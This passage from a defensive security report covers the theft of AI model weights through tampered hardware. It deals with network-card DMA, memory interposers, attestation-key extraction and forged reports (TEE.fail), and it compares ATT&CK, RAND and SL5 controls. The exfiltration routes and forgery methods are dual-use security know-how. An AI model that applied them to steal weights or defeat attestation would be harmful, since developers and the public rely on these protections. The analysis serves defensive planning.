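Before using the feature, a program registers the region of memory it wants to share, and the network card refuses requests for anything outside that region. The card makes this check itself, so malicious firmware on the card can bypass it. The remaining protections are the IOMMU and the access controls in the PCIe switches that connect the cards. Operators often relax these controls on GPU servers, because sending traffic between cards through the main processor for checking slows it down.

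On such a server, a malicious network card could probably read any GPU memory visible over PCIe without the operating system recording it. There doesn't seem to be a public demonstration of stealing weights this way, so the risk is inferred from how the hardware works. Its size depends on how each operator has configured the server.

### How long the weights take to leave

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. The table gives the minimum time to move them over each route at full speed.

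| Route | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple two-wire management bus inside the server | 1 megabit per second | About 6 months |
| BMC's management port | 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| Faster management port | 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
| Network card | 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| Newest network cards | 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |

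Real transfers are slower, and one altered card may not reach all the weights. In the example, each server holds about half the model, so a card that reads only its own server's GPUs gets about half.

The 40 seconds also covers only moving the weights out of the server. The card's port usually connects to other servers in the same cluster, so the attacker still needs a way out of the data centre. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as possible routes. It notes that the size of the weights makes them harder to steal unnoticed than an idea or an algorithm.

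That is an advantage at the edge of the data centre, where an extra 2 terabytes may stand out. It helps much less inside the cluster, where the cards already carry heavy traffic. A card using only 1% of a 400-gigabit link could move 2 terabytes in about 67 minutes.

The encrypted file's size also offers little protection if the attacker steals the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The attacker then needs only a copy of the file, perhaps from a backup that the company guards less carefully than its GPU servers.

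### How a GPU checks its firmware

Nvidia's GPUs contain their own root of trust. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

An attacker with administrator rights on the server therefore can't simply install their own GPU firmware. They would need a flaw in the checks, Nvidia's signing key, or an old signed version that the GPU still accepts and that has a known weakness. The same applies to someone who alters the firmware before delivery.

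*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the best outside examination. The researchers observed the messages between Nvidia's driver and an H100 GPU and compared them with Nvidia's patents. A small security processor starts first and checks the signatures on the files the driver sends before it lets the GPU's management processor run them.

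Much of the design is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of it. For example, Nvidia named one processor inside the GPU as the signer of attestation reports in a talk and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the part that users have to trust anyway. But the discrepancy shows how little a buyer can check independently.

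For attestation, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software nor firmware can read the key. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verification service compares the report with Nvidia's reference values.

These checks would be good at exposing an imitation GPU or one with altered firmware. They cover the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, so they might not reveal an extra part added to the board around it.

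### What confidential computing adds

Signed firmware protects the GPU's own code, but on an ordinary server the host's operating system can still read the weights on their way to the GPU. Confidential computing is a mode that keeps data away from the host while programs use it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The main processor runs the developer's software in a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never has.
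2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and blocks outside access to its protected memory.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared key.
4. The developer checks attestation reports from the main processor and the GPU, and then releases the key for the weights.
5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again before it sends them over PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own package.

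According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing protects the weights on the main processor, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, where the GPU protects them by blocking access.

In this mode the GPU also closes the paths through which a BMC could reach a customer's data, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The BMC can still see general information about the card's health.

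| GPU generation | Largest group of GPUs covered | NVLink between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (such as the H100) | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (such as the B300) | 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (in the NVL72 rack) | 72 | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink encryption out of Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. The Rubin rack, Nvidia's newest system, encrypts every bus, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). The rack is now in production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting confidential computing.

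On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, Nvidia found that the feature reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5% when serving a model with 397 billion weights. These are the manufacturer's own figures for one model, but they suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the feature off when a model fits in one server.

The operator still has to turn it on, and it needs suitable CPUs and a virtual machine. Developers often run training directly on the server, without a virtual machine.

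On Blackwell, customers can't yet get signed evidence of how the operator has configured the NVLink switches that connect the GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). The paper also leaves GPUDirect and network traffic between servers for later study. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia presented it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

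### Why the GPU still depends on the main processor

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, criticizes Blackwell GPUs for depending on the main processor's protected mode for memory isolation and code verification, which it says the GPU should enforce itself. It also criticizes commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that current products are meant to withstand, for excluding physical attacks.

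Gu and colleagues support the first point. The confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Such attacks don't always need physical access. *TDXRay* (2026) describes one on Intel's confidential virtual machines that runs entirely in the host's software. The researchers notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies in November 2025.

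The second criticism is a little too broad for Nvidia. The draft cites the company's white paper for it, but in that paper Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". They list "basic physical attacks" as in scope, and one of their goals is to stop devices on the PCIe and main-memory buses from leaking data. Nvidia can enforce this for PCIe because it encrypts that traffic itself. For main memory it has to rely on Intel's or AMD's protection, which researchers have shown fails against such devices.

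### Devices on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It can record or change the signals between the processor and the memory. Because confidential virtual machines encrypt their memory, the data an interposer records should be meaningless.

Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, as long as the key stays the same. This is a weakness because an observer who can't decrypt a value directly can still notice when it recurs, and can sometimes work out what it must be. Nvidia's white paper explains why this is unacceptable on PCIe, where the GPU changes a number with every message so that repeated data looks different. Intel's older protection for personal computers also varied the encryption with each write. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel has discontinued it,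 partly for performance reasons.

Four pieces of research have exploited physical access to memory since late 2024:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | Not specific to one | AMD's confidential virtual machines |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's SGX, including its attestation key |
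| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP |

SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

Intel and AMD have issued software fixes for BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypasses them, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on both attacks. The attacker needs brief access to the motherboard, which a member of the maintenance staff might have. The university says large-scale government surveillance, of the kind Edward Snowden revealed, could also provide that access, and that the attack leaves no trace.

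WireTap uses a passive interposer. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers could build it from second-hand electronics. They extracted the key that a server uses to sign its attestation reports.

The most relevant attack for GPU servers is TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers write that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, and that a hobbyist could build theirs with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

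With that key, they could sign false reports for software that had no protection. In one application, they also presented the Nvidia attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran the GPU work without confidential computing, and the checks still passed. The checks relied on the main processor's report to connect the GPU to the right server, so they didn't need to break the GPU.

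A developer's key server could send the weights' decryption key to an impostor. The attacker could extract a signing key from a server they own, forge a report, and receive the weights on an unprotected machine without touching the developer's hardware.

These results have practical limits. The attacker has to open a server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system and takes about three minutes. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel at a time, while Intel requires at least 16 channels of this memory for the protected modes. They used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that would be hard to hide in a rack. Nobody has shown an interposer that works unattended in a data centre for months.

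On a server without confidential computing, though, the attack is easier in one respect, because main memory may not be encrypted. A listening device on one of 16 channels might then capture about a sixteenth of the weights as they pass through. A patient attacker would probably look for keys instead.

### What the manufacturers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors.

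This position is reasonable for a cloud company with guards, cameras and trusted technicians, since Intel and AMD designed the features mainly to protect customers from the host's software. It is less satisfactory for model weights, because a developer has to consider bribed staff and servers opened before delivery. Academic work on AI attestation often takes the same position. *PAL\*M* (2026), which concerns attesting the properties of large models, excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs.

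The most practical defence so far is to check which organisation has the server. Sakurai proposes that a company sign a certificate for the unique number in each of its processors. The key server then compares that number with the one in the attestation report. A report forged with a key from someone else's server fails, because the processor manufacturer's certificate connects the key to that server's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. When the company sells a server, it can withdraw the certificate itself.

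Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. None of these schemes helps if the tampered server is on the company's own list. Sakurai explicitly leaves out supply-chain compromise and holds the organisation responsible for its suppliers.

### Network cards

Researchers have long known that a network card can be used to attack its host computer. In 2010 Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez, of the French government's information security agency, exploited a flaw in the remote-management firmware of a common Broadcom card. They ran code on the card from the network, and from there reached the computer's memory. In 2019 *Thunderclap*, by Markettos and colleagues, showed that operating systems could leave data exposed to a malicious network card even with the IOMMU switched on.

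Both results predate today's AI servers, and manufacturers have since fixed the flaws or added protections. The results still show that a card's firmware matters as much as the server's own software. Public research on the cards now in AI clusters is much harder to find, perhaps because the cards are more secure or because few researchers have the expensive equipment to test them.

Confidential computing is a good defence against tampered network cards because it treats them as untrusted. The virtual machine keeps cards out of its private memory and gives them only encrypted data. GPUDirect conflicts with this protection because it gets its speed from letting the card read GPU memory directly. A developer who has to spread a model over many servers may therefore have to choose between full speed and keeping the card out of GPU memory.

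Tech Edition reports that Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. This protects data on the cable, but if the network card does the encrypting, it handles the unencrypted data first, and altered firmware could copy it.

Newer network cards also have more control. Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU includes a "single control point" for setting up and isolating large AI systems, according to StorageReview. This makes a cluster easier to manage consistently, but also gives attackers more reason to target the card's firmware.

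### The bus that connects the cards to the BMC

Servers have a separate management bus, on which the BMC requests the temperature, identity and firmware version of other components. According to Moore, it connects the BMC to network cards, power supplies and the board that carries the GPUs. Any component on the bus can take part in these exchanges without proving its identity.

Moore also found that some BMC software handles the replies unsafely because it trusts the sizes that the other component reports. A hostile component might therefore be able to attack the BMC, and through it the whole server. Moore's examples are a counterfeit part, a second-hand adapter, and a network card "with its own firmware problem".

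Some Nvidia network cards can send signed device reports over the same kind of channel, so a BMC can use them to verify a card's identity. This helps only if the BMC requests the report and rejects any card that fails the check. The BMC also has to read some data from the card before it has checked anything.

In its simplest form, the bus is too slow to carry 2 terabytes of weights, which would take six months according to the table of transfer times. It matters more as a way to gain control. A network card that shares its port with the BMC gives an attacker a further opportunity, since all the BMC's traffic passes through the card.

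### Which entries fit

| What happens | Closest ATT&CK entry | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a GPU's or network card's firmware before delivery | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Attestation by the card itself |
| An intruder rewrites a network card's firmware | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | The card's access to main memory and GPU memory |
| A hostile network card reads GPU memory | No clear match | Everything |
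| Someone fits an interposer in the data centre | Hardware Additions (T1200), loosely | Any event that would reveal it |
| Someone fits an interposer before delivery | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Physical inspection |
| A hostile card attacks the BMC over the management bus | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), by stretching | The bus, which isn't an ordinary network |
| An attacker extracts an attestation key and forges reports | Private Keys (T1552.004), by stretching | The false report |

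MITRE's definition of Component Firmware (T1542.002) is broad enough to cover any card, so the number doesn't identify which part was altered. A hard drive and a network card with altered firmware would both be recorded as T1542.002, although the drive might only hide malware while the card could copy the model weights. An incident database that stores only the number wouldn't show that difference.

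The entry's tactics, Persistence and Stealth, are also a poor fit for a card that steals data by reading GPU memory and sending it elsewhere. An analyst can add techniques from the tactics that cover collection and exfiltration, but has to know that the card could do this, because the entry doesn't mention it.

Hardware Additions is the closest match for an interposer because MITRE mentions reading memory through DMA. But an interposer sits between two parts that the server already recognizes. It doesn't use DMA or present itself to the server as a new device.

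The detection advice therefore fails, because every analytic in MITRE's strategy for Hardware Additions depends on a newly recognised device. With an interposer in place, the server would normally list the same memory modules as before. Better clues would be an unexplained shutdown, a record of someone opening the server, or a photograph of the memory slots that doesn't match an earlier one. MITRE's strategy doesn't include any of these.

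The interposers are laboratory demonstrations, which MITRE's evidence rule excludes, so it would be unfair to blame MITRE for omitting them as examples. MITRE could still make its descriptions clearer by naming GPUs and network cards in Component Firmware and mentioning their access to memory, without claiming that anyone has attacked them in this way.

### The hardware entry in ATLAS

MITRE has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, which does mention GPUs. Its technique for AI supply-chain compromise (AML.T0010) has a hardware sub-technique. The description is only a couple of sentences long and states that attackers may interfere with the hardware supply chain, and that AI models often run on specialised chips such as GPUs.

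Unlike ATT&CK, this lets an analyst record that an attacker tampered with a GPU because of the AI system that used it. But the description doesn't distinguish altered firmware from an added part, and it leaves out network cards and BMCs, even though either may be an easier route to the weights than the GPU. It also covers only the supply chain, so it doesn't apply to an intruder who rewrites a card's firmware after delivery.

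An analyst who used both catalogues for one altered GPU would record T1195.003 in ATT&CK and the hardware sub-technique in ATLAS. Together, these would show that someone tampered with AI hardware before delivery, but not whether the attacker could reach the weights. The analyst would have to write that in the report.

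## What happens when an AI developer uses ATT&CK to plan the protection of model weights?

A developer that planned only with ATT&CK would prepare well for ordinary intruders but could easily overlook attacks on its hardware. Its coverage chart might look almost complete without a single defence against altered firmware or equipment. Judging by what they publish, Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to plan with ATT&CK alone. The guides that deal specifically with model weights cover hardware much more fully.

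### Which developers mention ATT&CK

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies for managing the most serious risks of their models. Anthropic's policy used to mention ATT&CK. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, included a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain capability. To meet it, Anthropic had to work out who might steal the weights and how, following "risk governance best practices, such as use of the MITRE ATT&CK Framework".

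Anthropic introduced ATT&CK with the words "such as", making it an example and not a requirement. Anthropic also listed RAND's report on model weights and NIST SP 800-53 as guidance, and asked separately for controls on hardware procurement. The plan could therefore cover threats that are missing from ATT&CK.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't mention ATT&CK. Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about its risks and which attackers the argument should address.

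For models that could replace rare weapons specialists or automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

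The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 audits, but not ATT&CK. It has one sentence on the buildings that house OpenAI's servers, which covers access controls and inspections. OpenAI has also announced stricter controls for its most capable models, including stronger protection and encryption of weights. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, in August 2026, so its commitments may change. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels to set its security recommendations.

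The industry also uses ATT&CK to study how criminals might misuse AI models, which is a separate problem from theft of the weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, lists ATT&CK among the frameworks that developers often use to model AI-assisted attacks (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

The 2026 rewrite shows only that Anthropic's main safety policy no longer cites ATT&CK as a sign of good threat modelling. A public policy doesn't reveal much about a security team's daily work, and Anthropic's engineers may well label their detection rules with ATT&CK numbers, as many teams do. Anthropic also covers weight protection in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with a Californian law.

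### The threats Anthropic planned for in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published an account of how it had met the ASL-3 standard. It had considered six kinds of attack: compromised employee devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud services, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and exfiltration (getting the data out). It grouped these into phases that closely resemble ATT&CK's tactics.

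Tampered servers barely appear in Anthropic's plan. Its examples of supply-chain attacks are altered software libraries, altered development tools and attacks on cloud providers. The physical attacks it lists are office break-ins, to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercion of employees. Its hardware measures are a restricted list of vetted vendors and managed settings for laptops. The hardware part of the earlier plan, from October 2024, was also about employees' computers, which Anthropic wanted to buy directly from vetted manufacturers.

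This doesn't show that ATT&CK misled the company, because Anthropic had left out state programmes that target it specifically, which are the most likely to tamper with servers. It reasoned that a model at this level wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. Anthropic also relied on cloud companies for much of its computing, and required its partners to provide equivalent controls, including integrity checks and protection against their own insiders.

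The reasoning no longer applies to a developer that wants SL4, because state operations are then in scope. The developer needs a hardware plan, and it won't get one from ATT&CK or from a list like Anthropic's.

### What a coverage score hides

Many security teams summarise their use of ATT&CK as a percentage, dividing the entries they can detect or block by all the entries. Enterprise v20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques. A team with no defence against any of the eight hardware and firmware entries, and full coverage of everything else, would score

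698 ÷ 706 = 98.9%.

If the team covered everything except the three entries that best describe a tampered network card (Compromise Hardware Supply Chain, Hardware Additions and Component Firmware), it would score 99.6%, which a dashboard might round to 100%. Real teams score much lower, so the hardware gaps would be a few among hundreds, and the score would give no reason to look at them first.

Weighting entries equally is misleading partly because MITRE didn't divide its catalogue according to risk. Altered startup firmware in Cisco devices has its own entry, ROMMONkit, but altered firmware in a GPU, network card, BMC or disk falls under Component Firmware. If MITRE split Component Firmware into four entries, one for each of those parts, the team's score would fall from 98.9% to 98.4% (698 ÷ 709) without any change in its security.

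An average also doesn't account for attackers combining several techniques into a route to the weights. They need only one route that works, so blocking 690 techniques doesn't protect the weights if the remaining 16 make up a complete route.

Weighting by attacker and consequence would help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 99 of every 100 serious attempts to steal a developer's weights come from criminals and one comes from a state. Criminals tamper with hardware or firmware in 0.1% of their attempts, and the state does so in 20%. A theft by the state does 50 times as much damage as a theft by criminals. Assume, generously, that a team stops every attack it "covers".

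| What the score measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the catalogue | 698 ÷ 706 | 98.9% |
| Criminals' attempts | 1 − 0.001 | 99.9% |
| The state's attempts | 1 − 0.2 | 80% |
| All attempts | 1 − (99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 100 | 99.7% |
| Damage | 1 − (99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.2 × 50) ÷ (99 + 50) | 93.2% |

About 99% of the remaining damage comes from the one attempt by the state. When risk is measured by damage, the eight missing entries account for 6.8% of it, about six times their share of the catalogue.

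The result depends on guesses, though. If the state tampered with hardware in only 2% of its attempts, the damage score would be 99.3%, slightly better than the unweighted one. Nobody has good figures for how often this happens, because so few cases are public. A developer would do better to keep a separate score for each kind of attacker than to publish one weighted number, because it could then at least see which guess matters.

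The 20% would probably also rise as the developer closed the easier routes, so the missing entries matter more when the developer scores high on the rest of the catalogue.

### How RAND lists the ways to steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) starts from the weights and lists 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that someone could use to reach and copy them.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
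|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Password cracking |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
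| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Defeating the physical protection of hardware |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Services and equipment the organisation uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes |

RAND acknowledges that ATT&CK influenced the list, directly and indirectly, but chose not to organise the list by ATT&CK's structure. RAND wanted to focus more narrowly on theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology.

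Ten of the 38 vectors concern physical access or the supply chain. Some, such as an armed break-in or a military takeover, do not involve altered firmware. Four are directly relevant to a tampered server: direct access to sensitive systems, planted portable devices, defeating hardware protection, and supplied equipment. A developer that defended against every vector except those four would cover 34 of 38, or 89%. That 11% gap is much easier to notice than the 1.1% gap in ATT&CK.

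Part of the difference comes from what each organisation accepts as evidence. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that weren't public. These criteria admit more than MITRE's current rule, but readers can't check private testimony.

### Scores for different attackers

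RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, and each security level should protect against the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough size of the operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
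| OC4 | Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state agencies, top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND then scored each vector for each class from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible). The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumes the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.

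A measure against a vector belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for the three weaker attacker classes and more for OC4 or OC5, so the measures against them start at SL4 or SL5. This addresses the main fault of a coverage score, because a developer has to choose which attackers to defend against before it can tell which gaps matter.

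The numbers come from interviews with 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, followed by workshops. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It overruled experts who said an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out.

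The experts largely agreed about digital attacks. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual ways into networks, which academics seldom study or only a few attackers use. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. Both kinds of disagreement affect the score for a state agency that tampers with supplied equipment. A 3 might mean that everyone thought the attack moderately feasible, or that half thought it routine and half nearly impossible. The experts did agree on the danger from insiders, who could also connect a device or swap a card.

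RAND gives reasons to think the scores may be too low. Some attacks are never detected, and outsiders often judge an attack by what it costs to develop. If a flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find, a state agency that already has one can use it again without paying that amount. The same would apply to firmware implants. The Equation group's hard-drive modules supported drives from several makers, so each further victim probably cost far less than the first.

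*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 vectors, again in nine categories, and five insight security levels. Its approach relies mainly on compartmentalisation, so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. Supply-chain assurance starts at the third level, and the highest levels may need separate supply chains for separate projects.

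An attacker could use a hardware implant to steal insights about how to train a model, even if the implant is too slow to steal the model's weights. A server's management bus, for example, is too slow to send out a large model's weights, but even at one megabit per second it could send a 100-kilobyte file of code in less than a second. Limits on outgoing data work well for weights but would hardly help protect such a small file.

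### Supplier and inspection rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard to defend against OC5 attackers. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning that it adds to NIST's existing controls. They chose this form because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and can easily see what is new. For hardware, the draft relies on SP 800-161, NIST's guide to managing supply-chain risk.

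| Control | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| SA-4, acquisition | Contracts that specify the security features of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), including attestation and tamper protection |
| SA-11, developer testing | Checks for counterfeits, the origin of components and configuration settings, and physical inspection |
| SA-20, custom development | The organisation's own version of a critical part if the supply-chain risk is unacceptable |
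| SA-21, developer screening | Vetting of people who can reach hardware development or critical components |
| SR-3(1), diverse suppliers | More than one source for critical components where feasible |
| SR-3(3), subcontractors | The same security duties for subcontractors, with checks on fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers |
| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | Tests on a sample of accelerators |

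In the acceptance test, the buyer checks that the host can't read the accelerator's isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These checks are good for testing whether a product works as advertised, but weaker against tampering. One altered card in a large delivery will probably not be in the sample, and a card with a listening device beside it might pass all three checks. NIST's text for this control also mentions X-ray inspection, dynamic analysis and penetration testing, which could detect more tampering.

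Tamper protection has to cover the accelerator's compute cores and memory, and a buyer can't add it later. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that customers have to approach the manufacturer before it completes the chip's design. A developer that wants SL5 in 2028 or 2029, the task force's timeframe, would have to be negotiating now.

Several supplier rules require little more than applying SP 800-161. The rule on diverse suppliers is hard to follow for AI accelerators because few companies make them, and the draft accepts other measures where there is no choice of supplier. The rule is more practical for supporting equipment. For links between sites, for example, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that one tampered device doesn't expose the traffic.

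The contract features and the acceptance test concern accelerators. BMCs and network cards fall under the general rules on suppliers and inspection and have no tests of their own. A buyer would be wise to write attestation and firmware requirements for them too.

The draft also restricts who can get near the hardware. Two people may enter the protected areas unaccompanied only if both hold the highest of five internal clearances. Suppliers' technicians need a constant escort, and someone logs what they do. These rules would have made the DarkVishnya thefts very difficult.

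Finally, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosed network that holds the weights. At 10 megabits per second, 2 terabytes would take about 18 days. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such limits in 2025. A limit works however the attacker got in, provided that the device enforcing it is sound, but it would not stop the theft of a decryption key, which is small enough to send out quickly. Under the draft, developers would also have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which its writers concede may make training across several sites impractical.

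### What ATT&CK still does well

MITRE built ATT&CK around intrusions that defenders have seen, and most attackers who want model weights will behave like other intruders. They will send phishing emails, steal passwords and exploit software that nobody has updated. RAND describes 15 vectors in its four categories of digital attack, but only in general terms. ATT&CK covers the same kinds of attack in hundreds of entries, with the real cases and log sources that a detection engineer needs and RAND's list doesn't provide.

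ATT&CK's advice is also useful against hardware attacks. An altered network card has to send the weights somewhere, and an attacker who rewrites firmware from the operating system first has to break in. In an invented example, a phishing attack has five steps, and the developer has a 60% chance of noticing each. An attack through a card altered before delivery has two steps. The developer has a 60% chance of noticing the transfer of the weights out of the network and no chance of noticing the other step.

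| Defences | Phishing route stays unnoticed | Altered card stays unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.0% | 40% |
| Better firmware checks (50% chance of noticing the card) | 1.0% | 20% |
| Better monitoring of outgoing data (90%) | 0.3% | 10% |
| Both | 0.3% | 5% |

With these figures, monitoring outgoing data reduces the risk from both routes and helps more against the altered card than the firmware check does. The calculation assumes that each step gives an independent chance of detection, which is too optimistic when the alerts come from the same logs. An alert about outgoing data may also arrive after the weights have left. Even so, neglecting ordinary monitoring to concentrate on implants would be a mistake.

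ATT&CK's shared vocabulary matters most when several companies are involved. A developer that rents servers depends on the cloud company's security team, and both can search their records for T1190 or T1542.002 without first agreeing on terms. Government warnings often use the same numbers. RAND's vectors have no numbers, and few analysts use the vectors to record incidents.

### Buying 250 servers

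Suppose a developer orders 250 GPU servers and wants SL4 protection for the weights they will hold. The developer can use each catalogue for the part of the work it suits.

| Stage | Catalogue | What the developer takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threats | RAND's vectors | OC4 attackers, supplied equipment, physical access, insiders |
| Writing the contract | SP 800-53, SP 800-161 and the SL5 draft | Security features, published firmware hashes, duties for subcontractors |
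| Checking the delivery | SR-5(2) and D3FEND | Sample inspection and verification of each part's firmware |
| Running the servers | ATT&CK and the 2023 BMC guide | Alerts for logins, new devices and firmware updates |
| Investigating | ATT&CK and ATLAS | Numbers for the report, with the affected part described in words |

The developer starts with the contract, because it loses most of its bargaining power once it has paid. It asks the supplier for platform certificates, signed device reports from the network cards, and a hash of the approved firmware for every part, including the BMC and network cards. It also asks the supplier to announce firmware updates before they arrive.

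A buyer who follows the mappings from ATT&CK to NIST controls will find SR-5, which contains the SL5 draft's acceptance test, but has to add SI-7, on firmware integrity, by hand.

When the servers arrive, staff compare the parts with the certificates and collect signed firmware reports from every card that supports them. They do this from a separate machine before any server receives a key to the weights. They also open 25 servers, mainly to photograph them for later comparison, because a sample that small would probably miss one or two altered servers.

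One network card returns a fingerprint that isn't on the approved list and that the manufacturer doesn't recognise. The developer keeps that server away from the weights, removes the card for examination, and checks the other cards from the same shipment. Because the server has never run the developer's software, a later break-in is unlikely, but someone could have swapped the card in the storeroom.

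The incident report lists T1542.002 and gives T1195.003 as the suspected route. Its written description adds that the part was a network card and that no weights had reached the server.

Afterwards the team updates its ATT&CK chart, replacing the single green square for Component Firmware with a line for each part. For network cards, a signed report is checked at every start. BMC firmware is copied and compared every quarter, and GPU attestation is checked before the key server releases a key. Power supplies have no check yet.
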